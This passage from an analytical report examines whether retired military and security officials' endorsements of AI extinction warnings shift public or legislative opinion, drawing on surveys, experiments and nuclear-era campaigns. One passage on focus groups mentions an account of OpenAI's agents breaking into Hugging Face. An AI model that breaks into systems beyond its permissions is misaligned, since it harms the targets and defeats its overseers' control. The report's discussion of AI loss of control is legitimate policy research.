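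Like IST's respondents, these experts think governments are unprepared and worry about companies gaining power over the officials who regulate them. Three-quarters expect companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over the state. Because the two surveys agree, IST's findings about weak institutions are less likely to reflect only the views of its own networks, though some people may have answered both.

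The council's survey offers no such support for the endorsers' central claim, because Brandt and Segal report no odds for loss of control or extinction. More than 70% of the experts surveyed considered a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. The experts also thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement, and neither answer suggests that they expect much from open letters.

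### What serving officials say in public

In September 2026, serving defence officials had to respond to a widely discussed extinction warning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI supported him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%.

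Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, answered an Anthropic researcher's AI warning at a defence industry conference in Washington on 10 September. He said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He thought the free market, collaboration across the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the possible harms, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

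Two of his colleagues talked about the race with China. One of them, Air Force secretary Troy Meink, said that winning and staying ahead in AI was probably among the country's most important military and economic tasks, and that the United States must not lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, citing Politico. He spoke after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development.

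Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, came closest to a concession. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* quotes him on 23 September as accepting that any technology has risks but calling "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. He was proud of how fast the department was adopting AI and said up to 2 million people a week were using its internal platform.

The Pentagon had made the same judgement in its January 2026 AI strategy, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues). Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The intelligence agencies also treated AI largely as a contest in their annual threat assessment in March. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, they called China the most capable competitor and warned that it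 aims to overtake the United States by 2030.

### Belief, role or selection

Serving officials may simply believe what they say. Their views on extinction are closer to those of IST's respondents than they seem, because most respondents also consider it very unlikely. The two groups disagree more clearly about what to do. Michael would rely heavily on the market, while the respondents want independent testing and, at least in cyber security, regulatory standards. But some respondents would have agreed with him, including one who complained that "leadership has focused too much on the risk".

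Serving officials' jobs also push them towards this position, because an AI company's caution can look dangerous to someone responsible for defence. Michael has led efforts to speed up AI adoption across the armed forces, and earlier in the year he fell out with Anthropic over its refusal to let the military use its systems for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026) describes a podcast in which he imagined having 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile and said he wanted a supplier "who's not going to wig out in the middle".

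The department's rules on official statements add to the pressure. A Pentagon official who privately saw a 33% chance of AI escaping human control would have to take the same position as Stanley when speaking for the department, or say nothing. Shanahan presumably felt similar pressure when he ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Stanley's office later absorbed.

IST's figures suggest that some serving officials keep their worries private. If 97 of the 111 respondents put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or more, only 14 put it lower. Williams said many respondents were still serving but didn't give a number. If there were 30, for example, at least 16 of them must have answered 10% or more, even if all 14 who gave a lower figure were serving officials.

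But people do not automatically become worried about AI when they leave government. In July 2026 Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, compared machines with human operators and concluded "Let the AI do it" (Stassis 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). This is weak evidence about views on superintelligence, because a person can trust an AI system to do a military job and still fear a far more capable one. A closer example concerns Mythos, an Anthropic system that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. A senior official who had recently left office said that giving it up completely would be like "unilateral disarmament", according to a New York Times report relayed in Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*. Stanley later used the same phrase from inside the Pentagon.

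Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is evidence to the contrary. Constantin reports that recent progress has led Christiano to see a meaningful risk. But he was an AI safety researcher before he joined the government, so leaving it probably did not change his mind.

Selection affects both groups, in opposite directions. A president who wants faster AI development will tend to appoint people who agree, and those appointees speak for the Pentagon. Campaigners look for former officials who are worried, and IST found its respondents among people already interested in AI. Comparing Michael with Mullen therefore exaggerates any disagreement between serving and retired officials.

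IST could help to distinguish between these explanations by publishing its results for serving and former officials separately. If both groups gave similar odds, that would suggest that serving officials are staying quiet because of their jobs. If serving officials gave much lower odds, that would suggest a real difference in belief, though that could be because worried people are more likely to leave. On present evidence, the rules and duties of office probably explain much of the silence about loss of control. They explain less of the support for racing China, which at least one official has kept up after leaving.

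## Whether military endorsements change people's minds

Even if Mullen and Wolfsthal don't speak for most of their profession, they could persuade people who neither know nor care what other security officials think. Their influence would depend on source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. Campaigners hope that high rank makes a speaker seem both.

Researchers usually use survey experiments to test whether military endorsements change people's minds. They divide a sample at random, show each group a slightly different message and compare the answers. Because the groups differ only by chance before they see the messages, a large enough gap in their answers probably comes from the message.

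### Wars and elections

Military endorsements most clearly change opinions about war, the subject generals know best. *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarises a survey of 5,500 American adults in the summer of 2012. Support for using force abroad fell by 7 percentage points when people learned the military opposed it, and rose by 3 points when they learned the military supported it. Republicans responded most. The summary gives no margin of error.

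The same three researchers found this asymmetry again in a larger series of experiments with nearly 12,000 completed interviews. In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (2018), Golby, Feaver and Dropp concluded that senior officers can "nudge" opinion under certain conditions, mainly by changing how legitimate a mission seems and, to a lesser degree, how likely it seems to succeed.

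A retired admiral who opposes building superintelligence is roughly like a general who opposes an invasion, so the larger of the two effects may better indicate how much the admiral changes people's minds. But a Pentagon official who opposes a halt could have the larger effect for the same reason. People also have less reason to defer to an admiral on AI than on an invasion.

The effect mostly disappears in elections, which are further from officers' expertise. In *Military Campaigns* (2012), Golby, Dropp and Feaver asked 2,517 registered voters whom they would choose for president. One group got only the question, while the other two first read that, according to recent reports, "most members of the military and veterans" supported one of the candidates.

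| What the group read first | People | Chose Obama | Chose Romney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the military | 837 | 45% | 41% |
| The military supports Obama | 841 | 48% | 41% |
| The military supports Romney | 839 | 48% | 40% |

The three-point rise for Obama was not statistically significant, because the margin of error on the difference between two groups of this size is nearly 5 points. Obama also did just as well among people who read that the military supported his opponent, which suggests the rise was noise.

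Independents at first seemed more responsive. Their support for Obama was 32% without a prompt and 41% when they read that the military backed him. The researchers call this 9-point shift significant, but only about 12% of the sample were independents, or roughly 100 people per group. With groups that small, the simple margin of error on the shift is about 13 points either way, so the researchers must have used a less demanding test or adjusted for other characteristics. When they counted independents who leaned towards a candidate, the gain shrank to 4 points and was no longer significant.

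Reading that the military supported Obama may even have pushed veterans towards Romney. They favoured him by 50% to 38% without a prompt, and by 57% to 29% after reading the claim. Only 168 veterans saw that version, so the difference could be due to chance. They may also have resented a claim they believed to be false, since most veterans did support Romney.

Golby and colleagues assumed that very few retired generals have much personal influence and that most matter as signs of what the wider military thinks, so their prompt described the military as a whole. If they are right, Mullen's signature will persuade people mainly by suggesting that other officers agree with him. Critics could then weaken its effect by pointing out that many security professionals want a balance between speed and safety.

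After the 2008 election, Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, became the first prominent serving officer to call for retired senior officers to stop endorsing candidates. Signing the superintelligence petition did not contradict that position, because the petition backs no candidate.

### The closest match

Climate change is a better comparison than an election, because a military speaker is warning about a danger that most people associate with scientists. For *A call to arms for climate change?*, Motta, Ralston and Spindel (2021) surveyed 1,702 American adults in May 2019, using an online panel with quotas for characteristics such as age, race and education. Each person read one of five short articles. Four were invented opinion pieces about climate change, attributed to either a climate scientist or a soldier with ten years in the Army. Each supposed author had one piece on environmental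 damage and one on national security. The fifth, for comparison, was about the history of baseball.

The soldier's article on national security had a large effect on conservatives. Among the most conservative people, the predicted share who believed that humans cause climate change was 16% after the baseball article and 38% after the soldier's. The predicted share who thought climate change very or extremely dangerous was 19% after the baseball article and 31% after the soldier's. The statistical test behind the first result met the usual standard (p < 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern this strong less than one time in twenty). The test behind the second met only a weaker standard (p < 0.10).

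Those gaps overstate the soldier's contribution. They come from comparing his article with one about baseball, so they also include the effect of reading about climate change at all. Motta and colleagues highlight no similar shift from the scientist's articles, which suggests that the soldier mattered. But even if only one messenger's effect is statistically significant, the difference between the two effects may not be. Each group also had only about 340 people, few of them strongly conservative.

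The researchers also chose an ordinary soldier, partly because they thought the public might see less political ambition in him than in a senior officer. A retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs has more expertise, but three decades of campaign endorsements may make him look more like a politician.

None of the articles changed conservatives' support for climate policies such as limits on power plants and an international agreement on emissions. Motta and colleagues suggest this could be because the articles did not recommend any policy. If so, the October petition, which demands a prohibition, should affect policy support more than a vague blurb would.

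An earlier experiment casts doubt on that explanation. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, recruited 1,850 people in July 2018 through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where people do small paid tasks. Everyone read an appeal about climate change that stressed either the environment or national security and, either way, called for more renewable energy and energy efficiency. The appeal was attributed to military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or no specific source, for ten versions in all.

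Military leaders strengthened the belief that climate change threatens national security, whether they made the security appeal (p = .04) or the environmental one (p = .01). They did not change how much people saw it as a threat to the environment. When they made the security appeal, they also had no effect on support for laws promoting renewable energy, even though the appeal asked for that support.

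The effect on threat perception was probably modest. Each group had about 185 people, and if their answers varied by a typical amount, p = .04 corresponds to a shift of roughly a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The researchers also tested eight combinations of speaker and appeal on seven questions each, and about three of those 56 results would reach p < .05 by chance alone. The military result is more believable than most because it appeared with both appeals and the researchers had predicted one of the two.

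Both climate experiments found that a military speaker can make a danger seem more real without winning support for a remedy. In the second, military leaders were influential only on security. If the same is true of AI, a general will be more persuasive about hostile states misusing AI than about machines escaping control, which is what the four former officials wrote about when they recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

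### When the speaker's party matters

In the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues, political leaders affected more of the answers than military leaders did. Republicans who read the environmental appeal from their own party's leaders became more convinced of the threat (p = .03) and somewhat more supportive of new laws (p = .09). Republicans who read the same appeal from Democratic leaders became more likely to call climate change a hoax (p = .05).

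When climate scientists made the national security appeal, support for the laws surprisingly fell (p = .04), as did belief that climate change was happening (p = .01). The public may not want scientists to lecture them about security. If so, AI researchers would have a reason to leave the subject to people like Mullen, though one experiment isn't enough to rely on.

Whether AI will produce the same backlash depends largely on how partisan the issue becomes. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (2016), Guisinger and Saunders ran nine survey experiments on international issues, including the rise of China, climate change and the use of force. Any expert, even one from the other party, could shift opinion on the least polarised issues, but on the most polarised issues people responded only to messages with a party label.

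The Annenberg Public Policy Center describes concern about AI as bipartisan, so a retired admiral such as Mike Mullen may currently be able to persuade people in both parties. If the parties divide over AI, Steve Bannon's signature will probably do more to reassure Republicans than Mullen's.

### Tests on AI itself

No known experiment has attributed a warning about AI to a general, an admiral or a former security official. The nearest evidence comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

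In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced their warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified and no longer found catastrophic risks implausible.

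This suggests that a real incident persuades people better than a famous name, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. The researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an argument about what AI does to people, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect. Conservatives may have distrusted these three executives in particular, and might find a retired general more persuasive.

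Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The final list included government testing of AI systems and a mandatory "kill switch". If people will accept rules like these for other reasons, a campaign for them may not need generals to prove that extinction is possible. The policies did not include a ban on superintelligence, which would be much harder to justify without the extinction argument.

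A longer argument can change minds, at least on the day people hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk, discussion and question session at Harvard in March about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

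The audience chose to come, there was no comparison group, and nobody varied the speaker's credentials. The split by familiarity still matters for security endorsements, because most of the politicians campaigners hope to reach are new to the subject. It is also a reason for caution, because the people who knew most were the hardest to move toward the book's position.

### Legislators and their staff

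Campaigners care more about a few hundred legislators than about the average voter, but experiments on legislators are rarer than experiments on voters. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the comparison emails described the think tank. The researchers counted link clicks, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance.

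Expert information raised this engagement by 28% over the comparison emails, and stories by 34%. These are relative increases, so a rise from 10 clicks to 13 would count as 30%. The emails also presented AI as either an ethical issue or a matter of technological competition. Offices were equally interested in both, so advocates apparently do not need to invoke a race to get a state legislator's attention.

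Attention may not lead to support. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. Clicking a link about AI is therefore poor evidence that someone will vote for a policy on it.

Personal briefings may work better. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described briefing about 75 members of a southern state legislature on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and chose at random what information to provide. Legislators took cues from their best-informed colleagues, and followed them when those colleagues changed position. Briefing one respected member of a defence committee could therefore influence several votes, and a retired general may find it easier to get that meeting than an AI researcher would.

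### An experiment that would help

A good test would show several groups the same short warning about superintelligence, attributed to a retired admiral, an AI researcher, an AI executive, a Republican leader, a Democratic leader or nobody. Only the attribution would differ between these groups. Another group would read something unrelated. This would separate the admiral's effect from the warning's, which the comparison with baseball could not do.

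Each group should answer questions about policy as well as danger. The policy questions should separately cover a prohibition, independent testing, and a crash programme to build superintelligence before China. The last would test the fear that security figures encourage an arms race. If the admiral raised support for the crash programme more than the researcher did, critics would have direct evidence for that fear, which they now lack.

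The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the admiral raised support for holding back superintelligence from the 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll to 67%, the same gain that military support produced for using force. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.64 and p₂ is 0.67. The value 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The required sample is about 3,900 people per group. With 185 per group, as in the study by Bolsen and colleagues, researchers could reliably detect only shifts of around 14 points or more on a yes-or-no question. A small study that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence on whether endorsers have a modest one.

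Testing whether military endorsements influence legislators would require a separate experiment. Researchers could repeat the emails that Schiff and Schiff sent, quoting a retired general in some and an AI scientist in others, and then track what the offices did over the next year. Public statements would be the most useful outcome to measure, because endorsements might make it safer for a worried politician to speak out without changing what she believes.

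### How much the public trusts the military

The effect of military endorsements depends on people trusting the military, and they trust it less than they did when researchers ran most of these experiments. In the 2012 survey by Golby and colleagues, 77% of voters had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military. By 2024, high confidence had fallen to 61% in the Gallup polls that Charles Dunlap cites, which predate Pete Hegseth's dispute with Mark Kelly.

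The public still trusts the military more than elected officials, and Maxey (2025), in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force*, finds that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq widened the gap. But researchers writing in War on the Rocks surveyed some 4,500 Americans and found evidence that people overstate their confidence in the military because they think it is the respectable answer. People who only claim to admire generals have little reason to adopt their views on AI.

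In 2012, 65% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in the military, compared with 34% of Democrats. This may be why Republicans responded most to generals' views on using force. It is uncertain whether they would listen as readily to a retired officer who contradicted a Republican president. When YouGov asked whether the military should keep or fire experienced generals who disagree with current policies, 48% of Republicans said keep them and 28% said fire them. Among Democrats, 85% said keep them.

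Frequent endorsements could erode the trust that makes them persuasive. A piece published by the Army War College cites recent research that military cues make the public less likely to see the armed forces as nonpartisan. In the 2012 election experiment, a single mention of an endorsement left confidence in the military unchanged but raised by 3 to 5 percentage points the share of people who thought most service members were violent, racist or homophobic.

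People might also trust endorsers less if they knew some of their motives. Zachary Griffiths and Olivia Simon, in *Not Putting Their Money Where Their Mouth Is*, compared 1,340 endorsements of presidential candidates with campaign donations. They estimated that, of 1,041 retired flag officers, about 80% endorsed out of solidarity with peers or acquaintances, 193 to advance their political views, and about 10 for material benefit. The AI endorsers may have different motives, particularly those who wrote their own comments, but readers can't tell from a long list of signatures.

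### Why an effect in a survey may not reach a vote

Most Americans already say they want limits on AI, so there are fewer people left to persuade. Bolsen and colleagues had this problem with Democrats, who were already so concerned about climate change that most messages could hardly increase their concern. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, found in a March poll of 2,200 adults that three-quarters supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, based on a survey of almost 6,200 people weighted towards Republican states, also found the public concerned about AI's future. These polls record people's answers when asked about AI, so they don't show that people would change their vote over it.

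A bigger problem is that few Americans will ever read a blurb by Suzanne Spaulding, and those who do are likely to be interested in AI already. In an experiment, everyone sees the message, and Motta and colleagues made people stay on the page for at least 20 seconds.

The effect can also fade. Both climate experiments measured opinions immediately after people had read the message, and Motta and colleagues warn that people may forget such a message within days. The combined loss can be large:

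change in public opinion = share who hear the message × effect on them × share of the effect that lasts

As a hypothetical example, if a fifth of adults heard that Mullen had signed the petition, the news moved them by 3 points, and half of that shift lasted, public opinion would move by 0.3 points. An ordinary poll couldn't detect a change that small. Hearing the news repeatedly could increase the effect, since the experiments usually tested a single exposure.

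Outside experiments, people also hear from the other side, and Golby and colleagues expected competing military endorsements largely to cancel out. On AI, a voter who hears about Mullen's signature may also hear Cameron Stanley of the Pentagon compare restraint to unilateral disarmament. Stanley has the authority of current office and can tell people that their government is already handling the matter.

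Even a lasting change in public opinion might not affect policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. It recommends mass mobilisation, which retired admirals are unlikely to lead. But its argument also implies that, while AI remains a secondary issue for most voters, endorsers could have more influence by persuading a few well-placed officials than by changing public opinion.

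## What earlier campaigns by generals and nuclear statesmen achieved

Retired officers and statesmen have previously tried to persuade governments on nuclear weapons, Iran and climate change. Their campaigns are better evidence of whether endorsements change policy than survey experiments are, because governments have since made their decisions. However, it is difficult to show that a campaign caused a decision rather than merely preceding it.

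### The call to abolish nuclear weapons

Lee Butler, an Air Force general, commanded the United States' strategic nuclear forces until 1994. On 4 December 1996, he and Andrew Goodpaster, a retired Army general who had been NATO's supreme commander in Europe, called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. The next day, retired generals and admirals from 17 countries released a longer statement with the same aim. The U.S. Senate's *The Future of Nuclear Deterrence* (1997), a hearing record, lists 60 of them, including 18 Americans and 18 Russians. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Over 60 retired military leaders call for nuclear weapons abolition* (1996) gives 61.

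The larger group asked the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals to between 1,000 and 1,500 warheads each. The START II treaty, which Russia had not yet ratified, would have let each country keep 3,000 to 3,500. The officers also wanted governments to take the remaining weapons off alert and commit publicly to eliminating them all. They set no date for elimination because they accepted that the nuclear powers would not agree to one.

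The White House replied the same day, saying that deterrence would remain "the cornerstone" of American strategy. At the Senate hearing in February 1997, Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, praised Butler and Goodpaster but rejected abolition as a near-term goal. He did not need to reject it as a distant goal, since the United States had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament, and President Bill Clinton had repeated the aspiration at the UN a few months earlier. A government can easily endorse a goal with no date because doing so doesn't oblige it to take any particular action that year.

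The officers did get attention. Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the hearing, opened it by citing the two statements and calling nuclear deterrence "ripe for review." Goodpaster was one of the three witnesses.

Nuclear policy also changed within a year. In November 1997 Clinton issued a secret directive that dropped a 1981 instruction to be ready to fight and win a long nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton Issues New Guidelines on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Doctrine* attributes the change to two things. Early in 1997 John Shalikashvili, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Clinton that the military could not carry out the old instruction with the 2,000 to 2,500 warheads under discussion for the next treaty with Russia. The administration also thought the instruction was a relic of the Cold War. The decisive advice seems to have come from Shalikashvili, who was still in office,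 though the retired generals Butler and Goodpaster may have made the change easier to defend.

Butler tried again in February 1998, this time with more than 100 prominent figures. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Abolition* (1998), they included Jimmy Carter and Mikhail Gorbachev. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that he pointed to progress since 1996, such as a US-Russian agreement at Helsinki on further cuts. But the measures Butler considered most important came before his campaign. In 1991 George H.W. Bush had taken tactical nuclear weapons off ships and bombers off alert without waiting for a treaty. The columnist who quoted Butler on this in the Los Angeles Times (1999) thought Clinton had never been very interested in disarmament, which may be the simplest reason the generals got so little from him.

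### The 2007 article and the Prague speech

Ten years later a more famous group made much the same case to a more receptive politician. The group got the idea of abolishing nuclear weapons from Max Kampelman, who had negotiated arms control for Ronald Reagan. *Band of Brothers Against the Bomb*, David Hoffman's review for the Arms Control Association of a history by the journalist Philip Taubman, describes how the idea spread. Kampelman argued for abolition in a newspaper article in April 2006 and again at a Stanford University conference that October. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, had kept his distance from the idea, but after hearing Kampelman speak he suddenly announced his support.

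Shultz then wrote an article for *The Wall Street Journal* with William Perry, Clinton's former defence secretary; Henry Kissinger, Nixon's former secretary of state; and Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their article, *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), argued that American leadership could end nuclear weapons as a threat to the world and set out steps towards that goal. Who wrote the article surprised people in the nuclear field more than what it argued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘The Partnership’ review*.

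Kissinger, who later turned to AI, had doubts. He told Taubman that he had signed out of respect for the other three and "might not have gone all that distance" alone. A friend of his told Taubman that Kissinger didn't really believe in the initiative and would have liked a way out. Readers of the article in 2007 could not have known this, which is a good reason to be cautious about inferring conviction from Mullen's and Rice's unexplained signatures.

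The article was just as useful to a politician despite Kissinger's doubts. Obama remarked that nobody would accuse these men "of becoming dreamers", according to a line from Taubman's book quoted in BASIC's *The Partnership*. As a young senator running for president, Obama could therefore call for a world without nuclear weapons and point to two Republican secretaries of state who wanted the same thing.

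Gary Samore, who coordinated arms control policy in Obama's White House from 2009 to 2013, says in *Making a Difference* that Obama first promised to seek a world without nuclear weapons in a campaign speech in October 2007. By Samore's account, outside experts turned the four men's message into speeches and policy papers for Obama. They included Wolfsthal, who much later endorsed a warning about AI. A campaign paper from July 2008 became the basis for Obama's speech in Prague on 5 April 2009, and the following month he thanked the four in the Oval Office.

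By the time the four published their second article, *Toward a Nuclear-Free World* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2008), nearly every living former secretary of state, secretary of defence and national security adviser had endorsed their effort. They also cited encouragement from Gorbachev and Britain's foreign secretary. They made their request more practical by asking the United States and Russia to act first instead of waiting for all the nuclear powers to agree.

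This is strong evidence of influence by the standards of the subject, because Samore can name the people who carried the idea from an article to a speech, and Obama often said that the four had inspired him. In *A Joint Enterprise* (2009), Steve Andreasen also records that Obama backed their initiative as president-elect, but Andreasen was hardly neutral, since he had discussed the idea with Kampelman before the article appeared. Samore has an interest too, since he had moved to a university research centre by 2013 and his essay urges foundations to keep funding outside experts. In *The Partnership*, a review for the Cato Journal, Fay was openly sceptical that a few former officials could change the world by force of personality.

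Obama had already worked on nuclear security in the Senate with Richard Lugar, a Republican, and he wanted a positive proposal to balance his attacks on George W. Bush's foreign policy. The four men made an ambitious goal respectable and supplied a list of steps toward it, but they probably did not change his mind about the danger.

Most of those steps got stuck, as Samore's account shows:

- Smaller arsenals: the United States and Russia signed the New START treaty in April 2010.
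- More time for leaders to decide before launching weapons: Obama left this out of the Prague speech because both countries' militaries were wary of it.
- Short-range weapons: Russia refused to include them in New START.
- An end to the production of material for bombs: Pakistan blocked negotiations.
- Ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests: Obama set no date for it, and it was still stuck in the Senate in 2013.
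- Tighter security for nuclear materials: Obama hosted a summit on this in April 2010, and others followed.

The speech was more cautious than its reputation. The European Leadership Network describes the speech's specific pledges as incremental, and Obama promised to keep an effective arsenal as long as others had one. The four men were similarly cautious. In January 2010 Shultz and colleagues published the article *How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent*. In March 2013 they warned that progress was too slow for the threat, according to The National Interest's *The Four Horsemen Ride Again* (2013). That June, Obama offered to cut deployed strategic weapons by up to another third if Russia did the same, but Russia refused.

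New START, the main treaty to come out of the Prague programme, lapsed in February 2026. Countries without nuclear weapons have instead backed a treaty that bans such weapons. Egel (2025), in *A History of Nuclear Haves and Have-Nots*, counts that treaty among the high points of disarmament efforts since 1968, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Political scientist Kjølv Egeland (2020), in *Who stole disarmament?*, argues that the nostalgic story of a lost consensus for abolishing nuclear weapons exaggerates past progress. He thinks this story helps justify the existing nuclear order and discredit newer approaches, such as the movement to stigmatise nuclear weapons. If he is right, a prestigious endorsement can do harm even without starting an arms race, because officials can cite a famous speech when critics ask why the arsenals are still so large.

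### Seven commanders and one treaty vote

New START needed the Senate's approval, so its supporters could ask specific senators for a specific vote. On 14 July 2010, seven former commanders of the US nuclear forces, including Butler, wrote to the leaders of the Senate committees on foreign relations and armed services. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Military Leaders and Bipartisan National Security Officials Overwhelmingly Support New START* quotes them as saying that inspectors could confirm how many warheads were on individual Russian missiles, which satellites and other remote methods could not. Shultz and Nunn sent their own letter the same day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Why New START is Essential to U.S. National Security*.

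Only eight former commanders could have signed, and seven did. The Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that pays for arms control campaigns, reported that the eighth, Richard Mies, did not sign group letters but was said to support the treaty. Opponents therefore could not find a group of former commanders to write a rival letter.

The Senate approved the treaty in December by 71 votes to 26. Approval required two-thirds of the senators voting, or 65 of the 97, so the treaty would have failed if seven supporters had voted no. The commanders therefore decided the result only if they won over at least seven senators who would otherwise have voted no.

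That is possible, but there is little sign of it. Two weeks after the commanders wrote, a group of U.S. senators told John Kerry, who chaired the foreign relations committee, that they would vote against the treaty if he held the committee's vote before the August recess. They complained that he had allowed only one panel of critical witnesses in 12 hearings.

The treaty's supporters also had stronger allies than retired officers. Joe Biden, then vice-president, led the effort to win votes. The *START Letter*, from another group of retired military leaders, emphasised that the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs (Mike Mullen), all the service chiefs and the serving nuclear commander supported the treaty. Mullen's support in 2010 carried the authority of his office and matched the president's policy. He had neither advantage when he signed the superintelligence petition.

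The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2010 that it was hard to find any credible leader who opposed ratification. This was a campaigner's exaggeration, but the commanders probably did make it harder for a senator to claim that the treaty would weaken the nuclear deterrent. Samore calls such people "validators", and the White House wanted them to support its policies and answer its critics.

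Even this success fell short of what the officers had requested in 1996. New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, just above the officers' upper limit of 1,500. However, Hoffman notes that the United States kept about 2,800 more in a reserve that the treaty did not cover. Its total of roughly 4,350 was nearly three times the officers' limit, and they had complained about stored warheads in 1996.

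### The letters for and against the Iran agreement

In July 2015 the United States and five other countries agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Congress then had a fixed period to reject the agreement, and retired officers lobbied Congress both for and against it.

On 11 August 2015, three dozen retired generals and admirals urged Congress to support the Iran nuclear deal. They included James Cartwright, a former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs (Washington Times, 2015). They argued that other countries would support military action against Iran only if the United States had "first given the diplomatic path a chance" (Anchorage Daily News, *Retired generals and admirals back Iran nuclear deal*, 2015).

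Opponents answered within about two weeks with a letter to Congress, which the campaign group ZOA published on its website. They wrote that the inspections had no credibility and that the deal would release billions of dollars to Iran's government. The letter began with 190 signatures, and The Washington Times counted 214 by 27 August. The signatories included John Poindexter, a former national security adviser to Reagan.

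Collecting these names apparently took very little work. The Jewish Press (2015), which was hostile to the deal, reported that five volunteers had gathered more than 190 signatures in less than a week, although its own breakdown by rank adds up to 188. A former official could probably collect signatures for a letter calling for faster AI development just as quickly.

Opponents of the deal had almost six times as many signatures, but Congress did not block the agreement. In 2018 Donald Trump, who had always opposed it, withdrew the United States. Officers on both sides had credentials and arguments in both 2015 and 2018, but the policy changed under a new president.

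The two letters together represented only about 3% of retired generals and admirals, based on Dunlap's count of that group. Members of Congress also heard from many others. The Washington Post's *Retired generals and admirals urge Congress to reject Iran nuclear deal* (2015) describes a "blizzard" of letters on the agreement, including some from rabbis, nuclear scientists and arms control experts. A member who had already decided could quote retired officers in support of either decision, so the letters may have helped members defend their decisions without changing any votes.

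### The admirals and generals who studied climate change

The closest precedent for the AI endorsers is a report on climate change, because most of its military backers had no special expertise in the subject. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, set up a Military Advisory Board in 2006. The board's first report, *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change*, came out in April 2007 with the backing of 11 retired generals and admirals.

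The officers prepared more thoroughly than a person who endorses a book. Researchers at CNA framed the questions, and the board heard from scientists, intelligence officials, and business and state leaders, and met officials and executives in Britain. The officers then gave their views on how climate change would affect different regions. They took the science from scientists, without trying to show that people were warming the planet, and judged what droughts, floods and migration might do to weak states. They called climate change a "threat multiplier".

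The board wanted the government to treat climate change as a security threat and include its consequences in military planning, according to the Wilson Center's *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (2007). Congress did almost exactly this in the defence authorisation act for 2008, which required the Pentagon to consider climate change in its next strategy documents. Bush signed the act in January 2008.

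There is a fairly good case that the report influenced the law, which followed it by less than a year and closely resembled its recommendation. Climate Diplomacy judges that the report was key in drawing the attention of policymakers in Washington. However, Bush had called for action on climate change in his State of the Union address before the report appeared, and CNA presented the board's findings as a response to that call. The officers were therefore to some extent joining a discussion he had opened.

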